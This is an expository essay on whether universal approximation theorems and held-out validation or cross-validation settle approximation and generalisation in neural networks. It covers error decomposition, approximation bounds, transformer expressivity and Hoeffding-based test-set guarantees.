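# Are approximation and generalisation in neural networks largely solved? The argument from universal approximation and cross-validation

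## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through layers of simple units, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each bird species the photograph might show. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs come close to those answers. The purpose is to predict the answers for new cases, and a network generalises if it performs well on cases that played no part in its training.

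Two facts about this procedure are well established. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. And testing a trained network on examples kept out of training shows how well it predicts them. Some people conclude from these facts that approximation and generalisation are largely solved, and that the rest is engineering. Whether the conclusion follows depends a good deal on what counts as a new case and what "solved" means.

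### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A large enough network can represent the target function, i.e. the rule that links inputs to right answers.
2. Training finds networks that fit the data.
3. Held-out data show which of those networks predict well.
4. So generalisation is a matter of measuring and selecting.

This is a composite. Different people hold different parts of it, and none of those named below asserts all four steps.

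The classic source for step 1 is a theorem in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. In it, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a single layer of units between input and output suffices for universal approximation if it has enough units. They concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units, or the absence of any deterministic relation between input and target. The successes of the time, they wrote, were "not just flukes". But "inadequate learning" includes any failure in steps 2 and 3, so the theorem mostly shifts the difficulty to those steps. The result has since become folklore, and lecture notes from the University of British Columbia warn students that they have probably heard it "invoked in somewhat mystical ways".

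Support for step 2 comes mostly from experience. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, theory is far from fully explaining why training works, but in practice fitting the data is "seldom a problem" because practitioners can always find parameters that fit all of it.

Step 3 is close to a founding practice of the field. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning relies on "one simple trick": split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank the resulting models on the test part. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' companion essay of the same title, he reports that model rankings tend to carry over from one data set to another, but accuracies do not. Hardt could therefore accept much of the "selecting" in step 4 and still dispute the "measuring".

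### Where the error comes from

Learning theorists divide a network's error into parts, which makes it easier to see how much each step of the argument covers. A loss function scores a single prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong species and 0 for the right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution of cases. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the training algorithm uses the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any predictor could reach. It is often above zero, because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to identify the species.

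Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, trace the distance between a trained network's risk and that floor to three sources:

- Approximation error is what remains even for the best function that the chosen architecture can represent: the risk of that function minus the Bayes risk.
- Estimation error (they call it statistical error) arises because a finite sample stands in for the distribution. They capture it by the largest difference between risk and empirical risk for any function in the class.
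- Optimisation error is the shortfall of the training algorithm: the empirical risk it reaches, minus the lowest empirical risk that any network in the class could reach.

To see how these combine, pick the best network in the class as a point of comparison and walk from the trained network's risk down to the floor. Going from the trained network's risk to its empirical risk costs at most one estimation error. From there to the comparison network's empirical risk costs at most the optimisation error. Returning from empirical risk to true risk, now for the comparison network, costs at most a further estimation error, and the last stretch down to the Bayes risk is the approximation error. Hence

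excess risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error.

Suppose the best conceivable bird identifier errs on 2% of photographs and the best network of a given architecture errs on 3%. Training produces a network that errs on 1% of the training photographs and 7% of new ones, although other parameter values would have classified every training photograph correctly. Approximation error and optimisation error are then one percentage point each. The generalisation gap, the difference between error on new cases and error on training cases, is six points, and the excess risk is five. Estimation error is a worst case over the whole class, so it is at least six points. The inequality guarantees an upper limit on the excess risk, but that limit can be very loose. Here it is at least 14 points, while the actual excess is five.

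Universal approximation bears only on the approximation error. It guarantees that this error is zero for networks of all sizes taken together, but networks of any particular size may fall short. The UBC notes describe the classical tradeoff that follows, in which larger classes of functions lower the approximation error but raise the estimation error.

Every quantity in the inequality also refers to the same distribution. If the network is trained on photographs from gardens and then tested on photographs from the deck of a ship, the inequality does not apply to the test result.

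Some disagreements arise only because people use "generalisation" in different senses. Learning theorists often use it only for the gap between a network's error on its training cases and its error on new cases from the same source. If an architecture cannot represent some recursive procedure, they count the resulting mistakes as approximation error. A user who sees the same network fail on longer inputs will call this a failure to generalise, and both are using the word correctly under their own definitions.

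### Training, validation and test sets

Practitioners usually divide the data into three sets. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, they fit the model's main parameters on a training set, compare variants of the model on a validation set, and use a test set at the end to report how well the chosen variant is likely to do on future data. The notes also give the standard warning against evaluating many alternatives on the test set. The best scorer among many alternatives has probably had some luck with those particular examples, so its score will overstate how well it does on new data.

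Cross-validation applies the same idea but makes fuller use of the data. In the five-fold form, someone with 1,000 labelled photographs divides them into five parts of 200. The first network trains on parts one to four and is tested on part five, the next trains on all but part four and is tested on that, and so on until every part has been the test set once. If the five error rates are 6%, 8%, 7%, 5% and 9%, the estimate is their average, 7%. Every photograph is used to test a network that never trained on it, which is valuable when photographs are scarce, but each design being compared requires five training runs.

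Cross-validation usually takes too much computation for large networks. Pleiss and Campbell (2024), in slides for a university statistics course, note that training even one network takes a lot of computation and that its random starting values call for repeated runs anyway. They recommend comparing a handful of designs on a single held-out set, without cross-validation. So when people say that "cross-validation" has taken care of generalisation in neural networks, they nearly always mean held-out validation in general. The difference matters little, because both methods estimate performance on the distribution the held-out examples came from.

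### A recipe and its magic step

Of any single author, Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, comes closest to making the whole argument. His *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025) criticises the trade-off between bias and variance, a standard topic in introductory courses. Bias is the error that arises when a method is too rigid to follow the pattern in the data, and variance is the error that arises when it reacts too strongly to the accidents of its sample. Recht accepts the algebra that splits squared error into these parts, but he denies that lowering one must raise the other, since no mathematical law prevents both from being zero. He advises using a test set to choose among models that fit the training data well.

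In another post on his blog, he lists six lessons from his own first course and calls all of them "terrible advice". The lessons are that a model which fits its training data perfectly will not generalise; that high-capacity models do not generalise; that good test error requires regularisation (some restraint on the model during training); that accepting some training errors can reduce errors elsewhere; that good prediction balances bias and variance; and that evaluating too many times on a holdout set leads to overfitting.

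In contrast to these, he proposes collecting as much data as possible and splitting it into a training set and a test set. He would then find as many models as possible that fit the training set perfectly, and keep the one with the lowest error on the test set.

Practice largely supports Recht on the first two lessons. Dive into Deep Learning describes networks that fit every training example and still predict well, and says that making such a network larger can improve it further. But "all terrible" goes too far, because the fourth lesson on Recht's list is sometimes true. The same textbook warns that training until the fit is perfect is typically a bad idea when the labels contain errors or the outcome depends partly on chance, as a patient's death does.

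In the forum discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, a reader objected to the recipe's last step. Recht had suggested that the law of large numbers might justify it, and the reader replied that someone who tries endless models on one test set is in effect fitting the test set. This seems mathematically right. The law guarantees that the average error of one fixed model approaches its risk as the test set grows, but this guarantee doesn't cover a model picked for its low error on that same set. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Recht and Hardt concede that reusing test data on its face voids the statistical guarantee, but they insist that the freedom to experiment is the whole point of the method. Recht defends the practice on empirical grounds, saying that in his experience it is incredibly hard to overfit a test set through repeated use.

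The argument has a larger gap at the step before selection, because selection can only pick out a good network if training has produced one. Recht himself says that there is "a lot of magic" in finding the models. If a thousand networks all fit the training data but did no better than chance on anything else, testing would show this, but choosing the best of them would gain nothing. Practitioners avoid that situation because of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some functions to others that fit the training data equally well. They can use held-out data to check whether the bias suits the problem, but not to supply the bias.

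This worry is older than deep learning. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet newsgroup, complained of "blithe assertions" that neural networks can generalise, and gave three conditions for this that are typically necessary but not sufficient. The inputs must contain enough information about the target. The function to be learned must be in some sense smooth, so that a small change in the input mostly makes a small change in the output. The training cases must be a large and representative sample of the cases the network will face. Sarle also held that one cannot use a method capable of fitting every imaginable function, which is almost the opposite of the reassurance people take from step 1. The behaviour of modern networks counts against that claim, but the training sample still needs to be representative. Sarle thought interpolation, where a new case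 is surrounded by nearby training cases, was often reliable, but he called extrapolation to other cases "notoriously unreliable".

The discussion of *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* also quotes Recht as saying that benchmark results do not predict how a model will perform on new data. He mentions medical models that fail when the X-ray machine or hospital changes. So Recht, who proposed the recipe, accepts selecting models this way but rejects the conclusion that it settles generalisation.

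### Three senses of "solved"

People disagree partly because they conflate three claims: that we can achieve good generalisation, that we can measure it, and that we can explain it.

The claim about achievement has strong support. Dive into Deep Learning lists computer vision, language, health records, protein folding and board games among the fields where trained networks predict remarkably well on new examples. Even people who build such systems disagree about how far this success extends. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that current models generalise worse than people do.

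Measurement seems the safest of the three, though only within limits. The researcher Maximilian Nickel has remarked that the field long considered validation a solved problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a benchmark score measures, at best, performance relative to one evaluation data set and one concrete learning problem. A claim about image classification in general, for example, needs further assumptions that the score cannot provide.

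Explanation is the weakest. Dive into Deep Learning calls it "a massive open question" why some choices in design and training lead to better generalisation than others. A writer on an online forum, reviewing mathematical work on very wide networks, granted that proving bounds on error might seem pointless when it is so easy to hold out a validation set, but valued bounds as a way to test theories, since a real explanation of why networks generalise ought to yield a bound that beats guessing. A commenter thought bounds could also be useful in practice, when data are too scarce to spare any for validation, or when they form one long time series, which is in effect a single data point, so that a slice of it makes a poor validation set. The writer was unconvinced, because the best bounds then available also weaken with small samples and assume i.i.d. data (independent and identically distributed,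 i.e. each case comes separately from the same distribution). That seems correct about those bounds, and it leaves the commenter's cases without help from either theory or held-out data.

### New cases unlike the old

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training and validation data and that of the cases met in use, as when a spam filter trained on last year's mail is used after senders have changed their tricks. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, as when someone who has seen red cars and blue buses recognises a red bus. Semantic generalisation means applying the intended rule to new cases, rather than relying on a feature that happened to accompany it in the training data. For example, if every fragile parcel in a warehouse has a red sticker, a network trained there to pick out fragile parcels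 may have learned about fragility or about stickers. Its score on held-out parcels from the same warehouse will be excellent either way, because they carry the same stickers.

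## Theorems on which functions a network can represent

Mathematicians have proved Step 1 of the argument, that a large enough network can represent the target function. The proofs have conditions, and the one that matters most in practice is how large the network must be.

### The universal approximation theorem

The classic theorems concern networks with a single hidden layer, i.e. one layer of units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The output of the network is a weighted sum of the units' outputs:

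G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N).

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed any continuous σ that approaches 0 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive inputs. He proved that for any continuous function f on the unit cube (where every input lies between 0 and 1) and any tolerance e above zero, some G of this form stays within e of f at every point of the cube, provided that the number of units and the size of the weights are unlimited. The proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't show how to build G.

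A classifier's target jumps at the border between two classes, so it isn't continuous. For such targets, Cybenko proved the weaker result that some network is right on all but an arbitrarily small part of the cube. The theorem does not restrict where the errors lie.

In the same year Hornik and colleagues proved much the same for activation functions that rise from 0 to 1, with or without jumps, and for any closed and bounded region. Their paper also contains the less famous result that n hidden units with a suitable activation function can fit any n distinct data points exactly, whatever the labels. One hidden unit per training example is therefore enough to fit even random labels perfectly.

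Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken proved in 1993 that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial. Pinkus (1999), *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, presents the result with its proof. The "only if" part is short. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, then G is a polynomial of degree at most 3 no matter how many units it has, so it cannot approximate most functions arbitrarily well.

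The proof of the other direction starts with a smooth σ and a single input x. If one unit has a tiny weight h and another has weight 0, and both have the same constant b, then the difference between their outputs, divided by h, is almost exactly x times the slope of σ at b. Differences of such differences give x², x³ and so on. Sums of units can therefore approximate any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, as Weierstrass proved in 1885. Pinkus then extends the argument to several inputs and to activation functions with kinks, including the ReLU, the most common choice in practice, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

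A network can be narrow if it has enough layers. *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations*, a 2026 paper, cites exact minimum widths for deep ReLU networks. When error is averaged over the unit cube, the minimum width is the largest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs, and 2. A network with ten inputs and one output therefore needs only ten units per layer, but it may need an enormous number of layers.

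### Building the network by hand

In one dimension, the construction is simple enough to work out on paper. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), the University of British Columbia notes quoted earlier, uses threshold units, which output 0 below a breakpoint and 1 from there on. Suppose g is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds M, and the network must match g to within e.

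1. Put breakpoints at 0, e/M, 2e/M and so on up to 1. This takes about M/e units.
2. Give the unit at 0 the output weight g(0). Give every later unit a weight equal to the change in g since the previous breakpoint.
3. For an input x, all units with breakpoints up to x are on. Their weights add up to the value of g at the last breakpoint before x, because the intermediate values cancel.
4. The distance from that breakpoint to x is at most e/M, so g can have changed by at most M × e/M = e.

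With M = 10 and e = 0.1, this takes 100 units with breakpoints 0.01 apart. At x = 0.537, the 54 units with breakpoints from 0 to 0.53 are on, and the network outputs g(0.53). The error is at most 10 × 0.007 = 0.07.

The resulting network is a lookup table. Whoever builds it must already know g at 100 points, and the construction involves no learning.

### The cost in many dimensions

With d inputs, the same method divides the cube into (M/e)^d cells of side e/M. For M = 10 and e = 0.1, ten inputs require 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells, and even a small photograph gives a network thousands of inputs.

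Sutherland points out that networks for arbitrary continuous functions need a size exponential in the dimension, so a cleverer proof would not remove this requirement. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that a function that is only known to be continuous can vary independently in many small regions, and a method that controls the error everywhere has to deal with all of them. Since working networks are much smaller than this, the functions they approximate must have some structure beyond continuity.

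Limited oscillation is one such structure. In 1993 Andrew Barron treated functions as sums of waves. He multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the products to get a total, B. He showed that if B is finite, some network with one hidden layer of k units has a mean squared error of at most C·B²/k, where C depends on the region and on conventions. The number of inputs no longer appears as an exponent in the bound.

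Zhao's presentation of the proof uses Barron's condition to write the target as an average over an infinite population of units. If we draw k of these units at random, the expected squared error of their average falls in proportion to 1/k, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. At least one draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network of k units with that accuracy exists.

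If C·B² equals 1, then 100 units bring the typical error down to 0.1 in any dimension. But B may be large. For a single wave, B is proportional to the frequency, so a wave that oscillates ten times as fast raises the number of units in the bound a hundredfold. The LessWrong post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* states that B can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If B doubled with each input, adding ten inputs would multiply the number of units in the bound by 4¹⁰, about a million. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions, however, Zhao gives a growth rate of only √d. It is hard to tell how fast B grows for a target like "this photograph shows a robin", because nobody can write it down as a formula.

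Deep networks can exploit the structure of targets that break down into successive steps. For example, two ReLU units can compute a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 over the second. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two tents, and adding a third copy produces four. Twenty layers of two units each produce a zigzag of 2²⁰ straight pieces, about a million. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same zigzag takes about a million units instead of 40.

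Matus Telgarsky used such zigzags to prove a theorem in 2016, and results of this kind are called depth separations. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved one for high dimensions the same year. They constructed functions that a small network with two hidden layers can express, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate well unless its width is exponential in the number of inputs.

The LessWrong post says most of these examples are too specific to tell us much about real targets, although it notes that they tend to share a sequential or modular structure. It also warns that trained networks don't learn some of these functions. In practice, a trained ReLU network has far fewer linear pieces than its architecture could produce.

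Sutherland cites a result from circuit theory about yes-or-no functions of binary inputs. If a program can compute such a function in T steps, a network of size on the order of T² can compute it too. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, that means something like a million units. This is probably the best general reason to expect that networks of feasible size can represent useful target functions, because it requires only that some reasonably fast procedure exists, even if nobody knows what it is.

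### Network size and sample size in one bound

Niyogi and Girosi (1994), in *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, put the tradeoff between approximation error and estimation error into one formula. They studied radial basis function networks, in which each unit has a centre and responds most strongly to inputs near it. For n units, l training examples and k inputs, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

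mean squared error ≤ O(1/n) + O(√[(nk ln(nl) − ln δ) / l]),

where the error is the distance from the best possible predictor and O(·) hides constant factors. The 1/n term bounds the approximation error and shrinks as the network grows. The square root comes from estimation error: it rises with n, since there are more parameters to estimate, and falls as l increases.

With the hidden constants set to 1, the small δ term ignored, and a million examples with ten inputs each, the bound is about 0.52 for 2 units, nearly all of it approximation error, and about 0.46 for 1,000 units, nearly all of it estimation error. This trade-off puts the minimum near 29 units, where the bound is about 0.11. The best n grows roughly as the cube root of l/(k ln l), so it doubles when the amount of data increases a little over eightfold. If n grows as fast as l, the bound does not shrink to zero.

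The proof assumes that the target is a weighted sum of bell curves with limited total weight, that the examples are i.i.d., and that training finds the lowest possible empirical risk. Niyogi and Girosi acknowledge that, for a different class of networks and targets, Barron had a better rate, in which (nk ln l)/l replaces the square root.

The bound is now poor guidance on how large to make a network. Practitioners routinely train networks with more parameters than examples, and these often predict well. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit. Niyogi and Girosi remarked that proving that networks with n = l fail to converge would require lower bounds. The formula also leaves out which of the many well-fitting functions training tends to select, and a preference for simple ones could make a great difference. Universal approximation bears only on the 1/n term.

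### From existence to a trained network

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020) point out in *Neural Network Approximation* that polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal approximators, and conclude that universality surely cannot be the main reason neural networks work so well. Sutherland observes that decision trees are universal too, though people say so less often.

Neural networks may be distinctive in how much they can approximate with a given number of parameters. DeVore and colleagues show that the set of functions a ReLU network can produce winds through the space of all functions so densely that it comes close to a great many target functions. But this reduces numerical stability. Two nearly identical targets may lie close to very different parts of this set, so a small error in the data can require a large change in the parameters.

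Finding the parameters is a separate problem. Sutherland cites a proof that minimising the squared error of even a single ReLU unit on a dataset is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such a problem efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This rules out a general guarantee for step 2 of the argument. It has little bearing on ordinary data, because hardness proofs rest on the worst cases, and practitioners seldom have trouble fitting their training sets.

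Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) show in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that even with unlimited computation, the limited information in a finite sample would remain an obstacle. They consider functions of d inputs that small networks approximate very well, and algorithms that can query a function at any points and receive exact values. To guarantee an error below e everywhere on the input cube, any such algorithm needs on the order of e^(−d) samples, however well networks can approximate the function. For e = 0.1 and ten inputs, that is about 10 billion samples. Roughly, this is because a small network can produce a narrow spike almost anywhere, and samples that miss the spike reveal nothing about it.

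The gap is smaller for average error, because a narrow spike adds little to it. If networks approximate the functions fast enough, there are methods whose average error falls almost as fast as 1/√m in any dimension, though Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that these methods may not be efficient to run. Even for average error, no method can match the fastest rates at which networks approximate the functions.

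Grohs and Voigtlaender advise against deep learning when high uniform accuracy is essential and all one knows about the function is that networks approximate it well. Real target functions may well have more structure, in which case fewer samples could be enough. But the guarantee would then come from that structure, not from universal approximation.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the bounded region. If the target is g(x) = 10x, the hand-built network above stays within 0.1 of it between 0 and 1. Beyond 1, all the network's units are already on, so its output stays at 9.9, while the target reaches 20 at x = 2. Adding a unit with a breakpoint at 1.5 could change the output at 2 to any value without affecting the outputs between 0 and 1.

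### Transformers and written-out steps

The classical theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs, but a language model must handle texts of any length. Language models are transformers, networks that split text into short pieces called tokens and combine information from different positions using a mechanism called attention. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text is.

*Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that one fixed transformer can approximate a target function at every sequence length if the function extends continuously to the limit of ever longer and finer sequences. If it does not, no transformer of finite depth can approximate it at every length. The function that tells whether a sequence contains an even number of ones seems to violate this condition, since changing one symbol flips the answer however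 long the sequence is.

Complexity theorists also study which problems a transformer can solve exactly at all input lengths. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers, its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and it answers without generating intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. The proof replaces each transformer layer with a fixed number of gate layers, so the depth of the whole circuit is also constant.

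Working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps is a task that probably lies outside TC⁰. The cups have only 120 possible orders, and each swap turns one into another, so the task can be done by a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states that it updates with each symbol it reads. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that transformers cannot simulate all such automata without intermediate steps, unless two complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are the same. Under a similar assumption, transformers without intermediate steps also cannot decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. These limits apply to a single transformer that has to work for inputs of every length. For any particular length, a large enough transformer could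 store all the answers.

A person following the cups could write down the new order after each swap. Language models do something similar when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal, together with later results in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, show how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
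|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite automaton, including the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a reading head along a tape of symbols. With each token, the transformer records one step of the machine. The transformer does not store the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head. It adds up the past head movements to find the current position, uses attention to find the last time the head was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then.

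Recent work measures written-out steps as a resource, like time or memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues on the minimum number of steps that various natural problems require. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that a transformer of fixed size can carry out any computation if it receives a suitable program as its prompt and writes enough tokens. Depth still matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one path through a network until it hits a dead end and then backtracks. The paper proves a limit on what one layer can do and matches it with a two-layer construction.

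Most of these theorems are existence results, and some idealise the architecture. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling values between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is practical. Even if some weights handle inputs of every length, training on short ones may not find those weights, so a model may still fail on longer inputs.

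### The sense in which approximation is solved

The question of whether a suitable network exists has had a complete answer since 1993 for continuous targets on a bounded region, provided the network can be any size. If some fast program computes the target, there is also good reason to think that the network need not be absurdly large. Step 1 is correct in this sense.

The open questions are mostly quantitative. DeVore and colleagues list several, including which types of functions benefit from neural networks in particular, and how much approximation power a network loses if its parameters must depend stably on the data. For transformers, which functions the model can represent also depends on how many steps it may write out before it answers.

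## Theorems on what held-out data can establish

Step 3 of the argument, that held-out data show which networks predict well, also rests on a theorem. Unlike the universal approximation theorem, this one gives numbers that practitioners can use, and its proof takes only a few lines.

### The held-out guarantee

Suppose someone finishes training a classifier and then tests it on m fresh cases, each an independent draw from the distribution that the classifier will face in use. Each case scores 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The average score is the held-out error, and the expected value of every single score is the risk. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two can be:

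probability that held-out error and risk differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

The proof goes as follows.

1. Take any positive number s. The held-out error exceeds the risk by more than ε exactly when e^(s × total excess) is larger than e^(smε), where the total excess is the sum of all m differences between score and risk. A positive random quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its mean divided by the threshold.
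2. Since the cases are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of m factors, one for each case. Hoeffding showed that no factor is larger than e^(s²/8) if the scores lie between 0 and 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(ms²/8 − smε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²).
4. The same argument covers a held-out error that is too low, which doubles the bound.

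Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for m gives m = ln(40)/(2ε²). Estimating an error rate to within one percentage point therefore takes about 18,400 cases, which the Czech Technical University in Prague's *Deep Learning (BEV033DLE) Lecture 2* rounds to 20,000. With 10,000 cases the margin is about 1.4 points, and with 100 cases it is about 14. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number, from 18,400 to 38,000. The lecture also mentions Chebyshev's inequality, which is older and cruder and would require 50,000 cases for 95% and 2.5 million for 99.9%.

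These figures are conservative because they must hold for every possible error rate. If a classifier errs on about 5% of cases, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of one percentage point with only about 1,800 cases.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network. A network with a trillion parameters needs no more test cases than one with ten, because the proof uses only a list of zeros and ones. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) explain that once a model is fixed, its risk depends only on the model and the distribution, not on the size of the class of functions the model came from.

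But the model must be fixed before the test cases come in. The derivation in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) starts by fixing a particular classifier, since its errors on the test cases are independent draws only once it is fixed. Training errors don't meet this condition because, as Zhao explains, the training algorithm chooses the function using the same data that is then used to measure its errors.

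### Choosing among candidates

Practitioners usually test several models and keep the best. The simplest way to allow for this is the union bound: if each of N models has a probability of at most p of getting a misleading score, the probability that any of them does is at most N × p. The number of cases needed for 95% confidence becomes

m = ln(40N)/(2ε²).

For 1,000 models fixed beforehand, this raises the number of cases needed from 18,400 to about 53,000, and for a million models, to about 87,500. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of models, so a team with a decent-sized validation set can compare a great many models.

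With 53,000 cases, the winner's true error rate is within one point of its score. It is also at most two points above the best candidate's true error rate, because the winner's score may understate its error by one point and the best candidate's score may overstate its error by one point. Both bounds assume that nobody designed any of the 1,000 models in response to other models' scores on the same set.

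The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats validation as ordinary learning from a much smaller set of functions. This helps explain why training error cannot serve the same purpose. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. If every setting counts as a candidate, the formula requires about 110 billion cases. Theorists have better measures of the size of a class of functions, but according to the Czech Technical University in Prague slides, the standard one would still require billions of training examples for networks with more than a million parameters. A validation set avoids this problem because training has already reduced the candidates to a handful.

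### What cross-validation estimates

The network cannot train on held-out cases. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which is about language models that grade the outputs of other models, notes that losing this training data does the most harm when datasets are small, and that safety datasets often are. Cross-validation avoids this loss, but its result is much harder to interpret.

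In the earlier example of five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 bird photographs, each of the five networks trains on 800. The practitioner will probably then train a sixth network on all 1,000 and use that one, although it has never been tested on held-out photographs. *Estimating Error*, a chapter of statistics lecture notes, points out that the cross-validation estimate is a little pessimistic because the five networks had less data. This bias matters less when comparing designs, since it is roughly the same for all of them.

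It is harder to tell whether the estimate describes the sixth network or the average network that the same procedure would produce from other samples of 1,000 photographs. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) studied this question in *Cross-validation* for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and the fit minimises squared error. They proved that cross-validation estimates the average error more accurately than it estimates the error of the fitted model.

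When the inputs are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's own error. The fitted weights determine that error, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted outputs. A classical result shows that the weights and residuals are independent. An analyst would therefore learn just as much about her own model's error by cross-validating someone else's data with the same inputs and fresh outputs.

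If the number of inputs stays fixed while the data grow, the gap between the two kinds of error soon becomes negligible compared with the noise in the estimate. In simulations with logistic regression, a simple classification method, Bates and colleagues found a small but nonzero correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's own error. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks. Anyone who needs a guarantee for a specific network can test it on a separate held-out set and not retrain it afterwards. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to that network.

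Cross-validation also tends to look more precise than it is. The obvious way to get a margin of error is to treat the n individual errors as independent and divide their standard deviation by √n. Bates and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10%.

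The errors are not independent, because two cases in the same fold share a model, and models from different folds share most of their training data. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of the cross-validation result without bias under all distributions. This is because an unlucky sample can push all the errors up or down together, and within a single run that shift cannot be distinguished from a better or worse model.

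The remedy that Bates and colleagues propose, nested cross-validation, uses additional runs. With ten folds it works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine.
2. Train a model on those nine folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results. Subtract the part due to chance in the small fold, which is easy to estimate because that fold played no part in training.
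4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average.

The average shows how far the cross-validation estimate typically is from the true error, and it sets the width of the interval. In a simulation much like the one above, the nested intervals missed the true error 13% of the time and the naive ones 28%, though the nested intervals were about one and a half times as wide. With 200 random divisions, the algorithm as written trains something like 20,000 models, too many for any large network. Bates and colleagues also mention proofs by others that simpler intervals become valid for large samples if the training method is stable, i.e. if changing one training case hardly affects the results, but they consider it unclear what the proofs imply for small samples.

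A more common and far more damaging mistake is to choose input variables using the full dataset before cross-validating. *Estimating Error* gives an example with 100 cases and 500 input variables, all unrelated to the output. An automatic procedure first picks the 25 variables that seem most useful on the full dataset. Leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each fold is a single case, then estimates the resulting model's squared error at 0.18, although the lowest error any model could achieve is 1. The procedure had already used the left-out cases to choose the variables, so they weren't held out. The correct method repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of variables, within every fold. According to the notes, many published papers get this wrong.

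### A theorem that joins approximation and cross-validation

A theorem in Modha and Masry's *Prequential and Cross-Validated Regression Estimation* (1998) is probably the result closest to the argument as a whole. It shows that when leave-one-out cross-validation chooses the number of hidden units in a network, the chosen network approaches the target function as the data grow. Halbert White had proved such convergence in a similar setting in 1989, but did not give a rate of convergence.

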